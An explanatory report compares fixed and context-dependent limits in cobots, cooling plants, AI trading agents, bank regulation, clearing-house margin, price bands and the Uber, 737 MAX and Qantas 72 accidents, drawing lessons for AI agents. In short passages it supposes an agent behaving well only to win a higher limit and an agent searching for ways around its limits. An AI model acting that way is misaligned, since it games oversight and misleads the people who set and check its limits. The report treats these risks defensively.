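Lucci and colleagues tested the three limits on a robot that shared its workspace with a person. With the combined limit, the robot approached the person 20% faster on average than with distance monitoring alone, and 460% faster than with force limiting alone. The second figure is a poor guide to force limiting in practice, because the researchers cut the permitted forces to a tenth of their real values. They did this to make the limit matter, since the robot was already safe to touch at full speed. With the real values, a fixed limit would not have slowed this robot. It would slow the UR5, another arm they mention, which can move at 1 m/s but is safe to touch only below 0.25 m/s.

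*Safe physical HRI* timed a robot moving objects while a person repeatedly reached into its workspace. The fastest of the five collaborative designs used a simpler combination of rules. The robot ran at up to 1 m/s when the person was far away and 0.42 m/s when they were near, and it stopped only for the person's head, which the specification does not allow a moving robot to touch. The next fastest design stopped for any part of the upper body. Measuring the distance from the robot's moving parts also helped, because measuring from its base requires adding the arm's full reach of 0.8 m.

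*An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 27 volunteers walked in and out of a robot's workspace. One design always assumed the robot's worst stopping time. Another continuously calculated how quickly the robot could stop from its current movement and shrank the safety zone accordingly, which cut the total task time by 60.7%. A simpler version that chose from a list of stopping times cut it by 53.0% with less computation. Much of the benefit came from knowing more about the robot, which is easier than predicting what a person will do.

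Calculating stopping time more accurately saves less time when the robot is slow. Manzardo and Vidoni (2025), in *On the improvement of the combination of Power and Force Limiting*, simulated a robot that only had to slow to a speed at which contact was safe. Replacing the maximum stopping time with the time the robot actually needed to slow down shortened a work cycle from 12.2 to 10 seconds at best. At half the speed, the cycle shortened by less than 2%.

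A company can also raise a fixed limit by making the robot less dangerous. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested a soft cover that triggers an emergency stop when something presses on it, without having to predict the contact. In a case where the robot could clamp a person, it could move at 0.45 m/s instead of the 0.13 m/s that ISO/TS 15066 prescribes.

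### Results from two factory cells

*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* reports a trial at two companies. A camera recorded where people went over several shifts. Software then replayed their movements to test several sizes for the inner zone, in which the robot must stop. For each size, it estimated the working time lost to stops and to slower movement:

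lost time = c_s × (rate of stops) + c_p × (1 − permitted speed / normal speed)

The weights c_s and c_p penalize stops and slow movement, respectively. A larger zone lets the robot move faster because it has more room to brake, but people who are only passing by enter the zone more often.

Suppose a robot loses 10 seconds each time a person enters its stop zone, and that a large zone lets it run at full speed while a small one limits it to 90%. In a quiet cell, people enter the large zone 20 times an hour and the small one 5 times. The robot loses 5.6% of the hour with the large zone and about 11.4% with the small one. If the traffic is four times as heavy, the losses are 22.2% and 15.6%, so the small zone is better. The best fixed limit therefore depends on traffic that the designers cannot observe before the cell is in use.

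In one cell, the researchers could reduce the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. This is far below the gain in the volunteer experiment, but the volunteers had to interrupt the robot repeatedly, and the factory trial left the robot's controller unchanged. Two cells are also too few to predict what other factories would gain.

The camera supplied evidence for a new fixed limit but did not control the robot. A safety engineer had to review the limit before use, so a camera error could make the recommendation worse without making the robot less safe, provided the review was sound. The companies would not otherwise have allowed the camera into a working cell.

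Even so, the researchers found no customers beyond these two companies. Firms worried about data protection and did not want to repeat a risk assessment for a cell that had already passed one. In a survey of German companies that install robots, 75% said safety standards limit performance, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation. The gain from a better limit has to cover the cost of reassessing the cell. Unplanned stops also make it hard to predict how long a job will take, and *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) names them as a major source of random variation in cycle times.

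### Learned control of cooling plants

A cooling controller chooses settings such as water temperatures, pump speeds and which chillers to run. Too little cooling makes rooms uncomfortable or computers overheat, and too much wastes electricity.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) describes live trials by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane. The controller learned from data which settings save energy and reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the controller's limits. Each action consisted of twelve numerical settings and a set of on-off switches. Some constraints applied to the settings themselves, so software could guarantee they were met. Others applied to future sensor readings, such as temperatures, which the system could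 only predict.

The first kind sets an outer limit. If the water temperature must stay between 6 and 10 °C, for example, no forecasting error can move the setting outside that range. The second kind depends on context, because a setting that is safe on a cool morning may let a full building overheat in the afternoon. When the controller found no action that met the constraints, it returned control to the building's ordinary system. The rooms stayed within their comfort limits about as often as before.

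Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from a neural network had cut cooling energy in its data centres by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the claim because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it. The same paper cites a 2025 deployment in a production data centre that saved 14% to 21%. That controller learned from recorded data, which avoids dangerous experiments on a running plant.

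How a bound is enforced affects how well it works. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that first imitated existing operation, after which separate software corrected its unsafe actions. It broke temperature limits much less often than controllers that were only penalized for doing so during training, and it still saved substantial power.

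These savings are measured against the plant's usual controller, so they don't show how much more energy the learned controller would save with wider bounds. If each extra degree of water temperature saves 2% of the chillers' energy, lowering the maximum from 10 to 8 °C would lose up to 4% in savings, but only in hours when the controller would have gone above 8 °C. An operator could measure this loss by alternating between the two ranges on days with similar weather.

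Operators have been slow to give such systems control. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) attributes this partly to the difficulty of running critical infrastructure with controllers that nobody can inspect. *LC-Opt* (2025) describes a plan to introduce its controller gradually. The controller would first run in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and its decisions are recorded for comparison with the existing system but not carried out. It would then control a small, non-critical part of the plant under supervision.

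### Applying these records to general AI agents

All these context models measure physical quantities, which hardly anyone benefits from falsifying. Raising a power line's rating does not make the wind drop, whereas fraudsters adapt to a looser payment limit. Low error rates for thermometers and laser scanners are therefore no evidence that a language model can safely decide whether a payment is genuine. These records are more relevant to protected readings, such as an account balance in the bank's own system.

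Power lines and buildings also react slowly. A conductor takes several minutes to heat up after the current rises, so an operator can often lower an excessive rating before any damage occurs. A payment may be irreversible within seconds, but a company can create a similar delay by holding large payments for an hour and checking them again before release.

Engineers can calculate how hot a conductor will get even in weather they have never seen. No comparable equation predicts whether an unfamiliar invoice is false, so a company has to rely on past cases, which may not resemble the next fraud. The company can still copy the lookup table by setting a spending limit for each supplier in advance, based on completed orders, and using the lowest limit when the records are unavailable.

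The method from the factory cells may be the easiest to copy. A company could record three months of an agent's proposed payments, replay them under several fixed limits, and have a person choose one of those limits. The agent would need no context model while it works. However, the record would be misleading if the agent behaved well only to get a higher limit next time. The company should therefore also test the agent with false invoices that it cannot tell from real ones.

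## Records of financial systems in use: trading agents, bank capital, margin and price bands

A trading limit can change the conditions that determine it, unlike a power line's rating. Financial records show harm both from positions that ignore risk and from limits that react to it. AI agents that used the same leverage in calm and volatile markets lost more in the volatile ones. Yet before the 2008 crisis, a simple capital ratio that ignored the riskiness of banks' assets predicted failures better than one that adjusted for risk. Limits that follow volatility can also tighten for many firms at once, forcing them all to sell or find cash.

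### Trading agents with constant leverage

Barton and colleagues, of the DX Research Group, recorded what several hundred AI agents did from June 2026. Users created the agents, which traded perpetual futures (contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money). Most had paper accounts, which held $10,000 of simulated money and used live prices. The researchers sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much the price had varied in the 24 hours before the agent opened the position.

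| Volatility band | Typical hourly price change | Median leverage | Positions liquidated | Median return, basis points | Example of a volatility-based limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5.0 | 0.7% | −10.6 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5.0 | 2.2% | −34.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5.0 | 4.6% | −44.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5.0 | 3.9% | −49.0 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5.0 | 3.6% | −54.9 | 2.9 |
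| 6 (wildest) | 1.75% | 5.0 | 4.3% | −98.2 | 2.0 |

A basis point is a hundredth of a percent. Liquidation means the exchange closes a position because the trader's own money behind it has nearly run out. At a leverage of 5, this happens when the price moves just under 20% in the wrong direction. If hourly changes are independent, the typical daily change is 1.5% in the calmest band and 8.6% in the most volatile. Liquidation at this leverage therefore takes 13 typical daily moves in the wrong direction in the calmest band, but little more than two in the most volatile.

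The agents also took larger positions in volatile markets, with a median of $3,500 in the calmest band and at least $5,000 in the four most volatile. Even excluding liquidations, returns fell from −8.5 basis points in the calmest band to −53.6 in the most volatile, so liquidations do not explain all the losses.

The last column gives an example of a context-dependent limit, which divides 3.5% by the hourly price change so that a typical move costs the agent the same share of its money in every band. An outer cap of 5 would stop the limit from rising further in calm markets, where a sudden jump could cause large losses for a highly leveraged agent. Barton and colleagues propose that software scale leverage to volatility, but they did not test this. The liquidation rate was highest in the third band, where the example limit would change nothing, so volatility is probably not the only cause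 of liquidations.

Trading frequency also seems to affect liquidations. Agents that followed price trends at the highest frequency setting held about 11% of the positions but accounted for 62% of the liquidations. Agents with the same strategy and a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. Users chose these settings themselves, so those who chose the highest frequency may have differed in other ways.

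In this record, leverage was a user setting rather than a cap. Users chose a risk tolerance on a five-step slider, and each step added about 0.4 to the leverage. If users named a leverage in their instructions, the agents followed it closely. The record therefore shows what happens when position sizes ignore volatility, but not how agents would behave under a fixed leverage cap of 5, which would leave them free to choose lower leverage.

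A setting limits an agent only if software enforces it. In an earlier tournament with real money, the slider for trading activity still limited trading when users' instructions conflicted with it. Agents on the lowest setting traded in 3.95% of their turns when instructions were insistent and in 1.51% otherwise. In the later system, written instructions routinely overrode the frequency slider.

The losses would have been larger with real money than they were in the paper accounts. The accounts left out slippage, the difference between the quoted price and the price a trader gets, and the regular payments between holders of perpetual futures. They also liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange would. The researchers did recalculate results at a common fee, while many other studies leave costs out. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found that only 47 of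 80 studies of complete trading systems stated transaction costs explicitly.

### A fixed exit rule that reduced losses

Barton and colleagues also compared each position's result with what it would have earned under a fixed exit rule, which closes a position once the price has moved 2% against the agent or 4% in its favour. The rule would have improved the average result by 39.0 basis points, with an uncertainty range of 21.3 to 56.5.

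Most of the gain came from the 3.2% of positions that ended in liquidation. The rule would have improved those by 717 basis points on average and the others by 16.6:

0.032 × 717 + 0.968 × 16.6 ≈ 39 basis points

The agents would still not have made money under any of the 16 exit rules the researchers tried. The best rule left an average loss of 9.5 basis points per position, although the uncertainty range included a small profit.

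The exit rule ignores volatility, as the agents' leverage did, but it limits the loss on each position. At a leverage of 5, a 2% price move against the agent loses 10% of the money behind the position in any market, provided that the software can close it at that price. Traders often set wider exit thresholds in volatile markets so that ordinary swings don't close their positions. In this record, wider thresholds in the most volatile quarter of markets made results worse by 69 basis points. Doubling the threshold to 4% also doubles the possible loss to 20% unless the agent halves its leverage, so a context-dependent exit rule also needs a context-dependent position size.

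The rule protects a position only if its exit order has been placed. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without exit orders. Barton and colleagues recommend that software open the position and place its exit order in a single step, so that neither can exist without the other.

### Two limits on the size of a bank

Banks have faced the choice between fixed and context-dependent limits for much longer than AI agents have. A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and lenders do. Regulators limit how many assets, such as loans and bonds, a bank may hold for each dollar of capital. They use two main ratios:

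Leverage ratio = capital / total assets

Risk-weighted ratio = capital / Σ (risk weight × asset)

The leverage ratio weights all assets equally, so a minimum leverage ratio is a fixed limit on the bank's size. The risk-weighted ratio gives safer assets less weight. Its risk weights are a context model. Regulators set them for broad classes of assets, or banks calculate them from their own data.

Suppose a bank has $3 billion of capital and must keep a leverage ratio of 3% and a risk-weighted ratio of 8.5%. The table shows how many billions of dollars it may lend if it makes only one kind of loan.

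| Loans | Risk weight | Limit from leverage ratio | Limit from risk-weighted ratio | Limit from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business loans | 100% | 100 | 35 | 35 |
| Mortgages | 20% | 100 | 176 | 100 |
| Mortgages, very low weight | 5% | 100 | 706 | 100 |

In this example, the leverage ratio is an outer cap that takes effect when the average risk weight is below 35%. The last row is extreme, but *Taking uncertainty seriously* (Aikman, Galesic and colleagues, 2021) reports that mortgage risk weights have fallen to 5% at some banks. At that weight, with only the risk-weighted limit, the example bank could lend $706 billion, and a loss of 0.43% on those loans would use up all its capital.

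### Which ratio predicted bank failures

Aikman and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Bank of England, examined 116 banks with more than $100 billion each in assets at the end of 2006. By the end of 2009, 42 of them had failed, counting those that governments rescued. For each ratio, the researchers looked for the threshold that best separated failed banks from survivors.

A leverage ratio below 4.15% flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived, a difference of 39 percentage points. The best threshold for the risk-weighted ratio gave a difference of only about 22 points. The Swiss bank UBS had a leverage ratio of 1.7% and needed state support, although a different measure, adjusted for risk, looked healthy. The leverage ratio missed the American bank Wachovia, which had a ratio of 5.6% but held many subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit).

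The study covers one crisis, and its risk-weighted ratios followed the older Basel I rules, which had only a few risk categories. It therefore does not show that the leverage ratio predicts failure better than modern risk models. Aikman and colleagues studied such models using simulated loan losses. A model that estimated risk from the past five years required too little capital after a calm period, then raised the requirement sharply after a crisis. For fairly risky loans, rated B, the simple Basel I rule performed better than the model while requiring two-thirds as much capital. For the riskiest loans, rated CCC to C, the model had fewer and much smaller shortfalls but required two to three times as much capital as the simple rules.

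Using more history and putting a floor under the estimated chance of default made the model safer. A typical portfolio of company loans needed about 20 years of data to reach the intended failure rate of one year in a thousand. The floor kept the estimated chance of default at no less than half its historical average. With this floor, losses never exceeded capital for loans rated B or better, and the banks generally needed less capital than under the simple rules. A floor on required capital is the same as an outer cap on lending, so this result supports combining a context model with a fixed bound. The simulation does not account for banks changing their behaviour to exploit the rules.

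### Simplicity, its critics and the use of both ratios

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made the best-known case for simple rules in 2012. Haldane and Madouros (2012) compare bank regulation to a dog catching a frisbee. The physics of the frisbee's flight is complicated, but the dog can catch it just by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant.

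In *The dog and the frisbee* (Bank of England, 2012), Haldane gives three reasons why complex rules can fail: they cost a lot to apply, they fit past data too closely to predict well, and they lead people to focus on meeting the rule instead of managing the risk. He proposed giving the leverage ratio the same standing as the risk-weighted ratio. In American Banker's *U.K.'s Haldane*, he suggested that regulators could also set minimums for the risk weights that banks' own models produce.

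Mortgage lenders objected to a strict leverage ratio. The Building Societies Association's *Leverage ratio review interim report* argues that it encourages firms to take more risk or hold fewer safe assets. If $1 of capital supports $33 of any kind of loan, a mortgage that earns 0.5% a year brings in 17 cents, while a risky loan that earns 2% brings in 67 cents before losses. A bank at its leverage limit can therefore raise its short-term profit by replacing mortgages with risky loans. The association's members hold mainly mortgages, so they had an interest in the outcome, but the incentive does exist. The association also points out that some failed banks, such as Wachovia, were not highly leveraged.

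Some regulators did not want the leverage ratio to stay constant either. Martin Taylor, a member of the Bank of England committee that oversees financial stability, dismissed the "glorious but spurious" simplicity of a flat ratio, according to Central Banking's *BoE's Taylor defends complexity of leverage ratio plans*. He argued that risk-weighted requirements already varied over time, so the balance between the two limits would shift if the leverage ratio stayed the same.

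Basel III, the international agreement that followed the crisis, uses both the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio, along with rules on how banks fund themselves. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) tested whether the combination helps, using 2006 data on 76 large banks. They flagged a bank if it fell below the threshold for either ratio or for a measure of stable funding. The leverage ratio alone did just as well when the target was to catch some share of failures below 80%. For higher targets, the combination raised the fewest false alarms.

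The combination also allowed looser individual thresholds. To catch 85% of failures, the leverage ratio needed a threshold of 5% alone but only 4.15% in combination, and the risk-weighted ratio's threshold fell from 9.04% to 5.52%. This is useful if tightening any single limit becomes increasingly expensive.

Buckmann and colleagues also found a sign that banks adapt to whichever limit applies. In most countries, regulators limited only the risk-weighted ratio before the crisis, and the leverage ratio was the better predictor of bank failures. In North America, where regulators already limited leverage, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failures better. This fits Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, though other differences between the regions could explain it. An AI agent that searches for ways around a limit could have the same effect,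 so a company should monitor at least one quantity that the agent's limits do not cover.

### Margin calls in March 2020

Margin is a deposit that traders pay to cover possible losses. Many trades in derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another price, go through a clearing house, which stands between the buyer and the seller and bears the loss if one of them cannot pay. Each trader therefore deposits initial margin, enough to cover what the position could lose before the clearing house can close it. Traders also pay variation margin, usually every day, to settle losses that have already occurred.

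If daily price changes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the initial margin that covers 99% of possible outcomes over T days is:

margin = 2.33 × σ × √T × value of the position

If daily volatility (σ) is 1% and closing the position takes two days, a trader has to deposit initial margin of 3.3% of the position's value, so $1 million supports a position of about $30 million. If σ rises to 3%, the margin rises to 9.9% and the same $1 million supports only about $10 million. Initial margin is therefore a context-dependent limit on position size that tightens as volatility rises.

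The start of the Covid-19 pandemic tested these limits. The Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO's *Review of margining practices* (2022) found that the initial margin that clearing houses required rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and mid-March 2020. For exchange-traded derivatives, the increase was 62%. Daily variation margin payments rose from about $25 billion in February to a peak of $140 billion on 9 March.

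For the review, clearing houses recalculated each day's margin as if traders had kept their positions from the start of March. This recalculated margin rose about as much as actual margin did, so most of the increase came from volatility and the models' response to it, not from larger positions.

For derivatives that do not go through a clearing house, many firms calculate initial margin with a standard model designed to react slowly to volatility. Average collateral for regulatory initial margin in these markets rose only from $47.5 billion in February to $50.7 billion in March, although key underlying markets were similarly volatile. The comparison with cleared derivatives is imperfect because the contracts differ and other collateral in the uncleared markets rose much more.

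The higher margin protected the clearing houses. At many of them, some positions could have lost more than their margin covered, but the shortfalls were generally less than 15% of the funds that clearing houses keep for defaults. More than half of the traders surveyed reported no significant increase in their need for cash. However, central banks were supporting the markets at the time, so the episode does not show what would have happened without that support.

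Clearing houses can reduce the increase by charging more in calm periods. A floor sets a minimum for the volatility used in the calculation. A buffer is extra margin that the clearing house collects in normal times and can use up when requirements rise. The table applies both to the example above, with volatility rising from 1% to 3%.

| Design | Margin when calm | Margin in the crisis | Increase | Position that $1 million supports when calm |
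|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor or buffer | 3.3% | 9.9% | 3 times | $30 million |
| Buffer of 25% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 2.4 times | $24 million |
| Volatility floor of 1.5% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 2 times | $20 million |
| Fixed at the crisis level | 9.9% | 9.9% | None | $10 million |

All four designs require the same margin in the crisis. They differ in how much trading they prevent beforehand and how much cash traders must add when volatility rises. A clearing house could also raise margin more slowly, but if a trader defaulted in the meantime, the trader's margin might not cover the loss.

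Most clearing houses in the review used at least one tool of this kind, and around 40% stated how fast they would let margin rise. Their tolerances ranged from 25% to 80% over five days. A published tolerance helps traders decide how much cash to keep in reserve, but does not reduce the margin they eventually owe.

### Price bands on 24 August 2015

US exchanges use a context-dependent limit, called Limit Up-Limit Down, on the prices at which shares can trade. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved it in 2012. According to an SEC bulletin, it followed the unusually volatile trading of 6 May 2010, which affected many individual securities but was not broad enough to trigger a market-wide halt. The SEC made the limit permanent in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

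The software sets a band around a reference price, which is the average over the previous five minutes. If the reference price is $100 and the band is 5%, the share can trade only between $95 and $105. If trading stays at the edge of the band, the exchange pauses it for five minutes. The percentage is fixed, but the permitted prices move with the market, so a share that falls by half a percent a minute can lose a lot of value without leaving its band, as in the simulated agent crashes described earlier.

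On Monday 24 August 2015, the price bands caused an unusual number of pauses. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reports more than 1,000 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade like company shares. The largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of US shares had fallen more than 5% before the market opened, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). It was down 7.8% by 9:35 and ended the day down 4.2%.

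The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500 and have nearly identical contents. Two followed the price of S&P 500 futures fairly closely, while the third had two trading pauses and traded far from it. Between the third fund's pauses, the gap between its best buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times its usual size, compared with about six times for the other two. Of 462 funds in the analysis, 90 had at least one pause, 50 had more than four, and one had 11.

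A faulty context reading contributed to the pauses. If a security had no trade in the opening auction, the software set the first reference price halfway between the opening offers to buy and to sell. Suppose a fund is worth $95, but the best buyer offers $60 and the best seller asks $100. The reference price is then $80, and a 5% band permits trades only between $76 and $84, so nobody can trade at $95. According to an SEC document, the exchanges considered such reference prices skewed, and most pauses occurred in securities without an opening trade.

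Another limit failed in the opposite direction that morning. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index is meant to pause all US share trading for 15 minutes. But many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, and the official index used their closing prices from Friday until they opened. The SEC reports that the index fell only 5.2%, too little to start the pause, while the largest fund tracking it fell 7.8%. Nobody can know whether a pause would have helped, but by the rule's own standard, the old prices wrongly allowed trading to continue.

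Since July 2016, the reference price for a security without an opening trade has been the previous day's close, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves "Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan Amendment to Prevent Trading Pauses*. This prevents a few extreme offers from distorting the reference price. But the previous close is out of date after bad news overnight, so using it could still cause pauses when the fair price of many funds has fallen by more than their bands allow.

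An SEC analysis found that liquidity, the ease of buying or selling without moving the price, fell about as much around limit events as around other large price moves, so the trading pauses may not have caused the fall. Either liquidity would have fallen anyway, or traders withdrew because they expected the limit.

### Limits that tighten for everyone at once

Margin and price bands protect against the failure of one trader or a sudden fall in one share, but a crisis affects many traders and shares at once. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that a fund's correlation with the S&P 500 strongly predicted whether its trading paused. The funds that moved with the market reached their limits together, when investors would normally have used one fund to hedge or price another.

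The danger is greater when a tighter limit forces traders to sell. Suppose a group of funds holds $100 billion of shares with $5 billion of its own money, the most that a leverage limit of 20 allows. Prices fall by 1%, so the funds lose $1 billion and have $4 billion of their own money left. If the limit stays at 20, they must sell $19 billion of shares to get down to $80 billion. If higher volatility also cuts the limit to 15, they must sell $39 billion to get down to $60 billion.

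If every $10 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.5%, the first round of selling causes a further fall of about 1% under the constant limit and 2% under the varying one. That fall reduces the funds' money again and may raise measured volatility, which tightens the varying limit further. One small fund could follow the same rule without moving the price, so testing the rule on a single fund would not reveal the problem.

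Forced sales can therefore still happen under a fixed limit, but the limit does not add to them by tightening. Unused room under the limit reduces forced sales whether the limit is fixed or tightens. If the funds had held only $50 billion, they would have had $4.5 billion left after the fall and could have kept all their shares even at a limit of 15. Floors and buffers create this room by keeping traders from using the full limit in calm markets.

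Context-dependent limits can also loosen together. After several quiet years, risk models that use only recent data allow many banks to hold more assets for the same capital. The banks then enter the next crisis with less protection against losses, and the limits tighten when capital is hardest to raise. The harm done when limits tighten together depends partly on how far they loosened beforehand.

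Differences between margin models can keep traders from all having to act at the same moment, but they also make the total demand for cash harder to predict. In March 2020, some clearing houses for exchange-traded derivatives did not raise total margin, while others more than doubled it.

AI agents may be especially likely to reach their limits together because many of them run on the same model. In the earlier tournament recorded by Barton and colleagues, every agent used the same language model, and 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. Over 21 days, the researchers counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes, an average of more than one every ten minutes. If software had set each agent's leverage from the same volatility reading, a sharp price move could have forced many of them to sell at once. As in the simulated crashes,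 blocking new positions would be safer than selling existing ones, provided the agents did not start with too much leverage.

Agents that only make payments face a milder version of the problem. If thousands of companies use the same fraud score and it rises by mistake, their agents may all stop paying suppliers on the same day. A fallback limit that still permits small payments to established suppliers would keep most of those suppliers trading, but it would let some fraud through if the higher score was correct.

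A company that runs many agents can check for this problem with the method from the margin review. It can hold the agents' positions or planned payments constant, recalculate every limit for each day of a past crisis, and add up how much the agents would have had to sell or leave unpaid. If the total is large compared with normal trading or the company's daily payments, the limits are unsafe for the agents as a group, even if they look safe for each agent.

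## Accident and incident reports

Accident investigators trace failures step by step, including what the software measured and which limit it applied. In the cases below, a fixed limit held back a car's braking when it was needed, false readings made protective software push aircraft towards the ground, and loose or missing limits let large sums leave an account. A better reading or a well-placed cap would have reduced the harm in most of these cases. The reports contain much less evidence on how often limits prevent accidents, or what problems they cause in routine operation.

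### A braking limit that relied on an attentive driver

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes two fixed limits on the software's braking. The software could slow the car by at most 7 m/s², just over three-quarters of what the brakes could achieve on that road. It could also change the braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the maximum took 1.4 seconds.

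If avoiding a collision required more than these limits allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency:

1. It held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the driver took over.
2. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, it then braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

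Uber told investigators that it added the one-second wait because false alarms would have made the car brake violently. The design relied on the driver to handle real emergencies, but the driver was looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and the software gave no alert when the wait began.

The third step made the car brake less hard in the most dangerous situations. If braking at 6.9 m/s² could avoid a collision, the car would brake hard, but if avoiding it took 7.1 m/s², the car would only slow gradually, even though hard braking would have made the impact much less severe. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it also brakes up to its limit to reduce the force of a collision.

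The NTSB's timeline allows a rough estimate of how much each limit mattered. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph about 22 m from the point of collision.

| Braking after the software recognised the emergency | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| No wait, but both limits in force | About 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | About 18 mph |
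| 9 m/s² immediately, the most the car could achieve | None, the car stops 1.5 m short |

Real brakes take a moment to build up pressure. With a 0.2-second delay, the car in the last row would still hit the pedestrian at about 14 mph. Removing only the wait would have made little difference, because the limit on how quickly braking could change would have kept it below 7 m/s² until impact.

The limits would not have mattered if the software had tracked the woman's movement correctly. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the class changed. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. If it had kept the record, it could have detected that something was crossing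 the road, even without classifying her correctly. The car was still 74 m away 3.9 seconds before the crash, and braking at about 3 m/s² from that point would have stopped it in time.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber made that estimate knowing exactly which situation the software had to handle.

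The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank two conflicting commands. Software can use the lower of two payment limits, but the more cautious of two braking commands is usually the larger one, so the designers have to decide explicitly which system takes priority.

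### A limit on each activation but not on the total

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called MCAS, which lowers the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is too high. It does this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, identified three faults in how MCAS used and limited this power:

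- It relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor.
- If the reading stayed high, it acted again five seconds after the pilots released the switch that moves the stabiliser.
- Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of how far it had already moved.

Mechanics had installed a repaired sensor with a 21-degree error on the aircraft that crashed first, Lion Air Flight 610 (Bellamy, 2019). MCAS therefore kept lowering the nose even though the aircraft was flying normally.

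If each activation moves the stabiliser by m degrees, the total after n activations is:

total movement = n × m − whatever the pilots have reversed

The design assumed that the pilots would completely reverse each movement before the next one. During development, Boeing had also raised the maximum movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. If the pilots reverse nothing, the movements can add up to 5 degrees after two activations at the higher limit, but reaching 5 degrees takes nine activations at the lower one. Keeping the lower limit would have given the pilots more time, but the movements would still have added up. The office-supplies agent exceeded its daily budget in the same way, by making three permitted purchases of $90.

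Boeing had also weakened an older safeguard. On other 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupts any automatic command that lowers the nose. MCAS had to work while the pilots were pulling back, so Boeing disabled this interruption whenever MCAS was active.

The safety assessment relied on pilots to make up for these gaps. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing had not examined repeated false activations, which require the crew to keep responding to the same fault while other warnings distract them.

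Boeing's redesigned software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and keeps MCAS inactive if they disagree, because a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. This fallback is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. A separate limit allows MCAS to act only once each time the angle becomes too high, and the angle must return to normal before it can act again.

The third change is an outer cap on MCAS, which must stop moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft's pitch with the elevators, the movable surfaces on the stabiliser. The permitted stabiliser position depends on flight conditions, but the requirement that pilots keep enough control is constant.

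Even without a cap, comparing the sensors would have prevented the false activation on Lion Air's aircraft. The cap protects against faults that the comparison misses, such as ice that affects both sensors in the same way.

### When tightening a limit causes the harm

On 7 October 2008, false data from one of the three computers supplying angle-of-attack data made Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, pitch down twice over the Indian Ocean. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report of 2011, at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members were injured, 12 people seriously, with many of them hitting the ceiling. The aircraft lost 690 feet in the first descent before the pilots recovered.

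The A330's software normally protects against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because the angle of attack is too high. It restricts how far the pilots can raise the nose and lowers the nose itself if necessary. This is a context-dependent limit that tightens as the measured angle of attack rises.

One of the three computers began to send brief, very high false values. The flight-control software was meant to ignore such spikes. It normally used the average of the first two computers' values. If either value differed too much from the median of all three, the software kept the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the current average again. A second spike that arrived exactly at that moment could pass the check.

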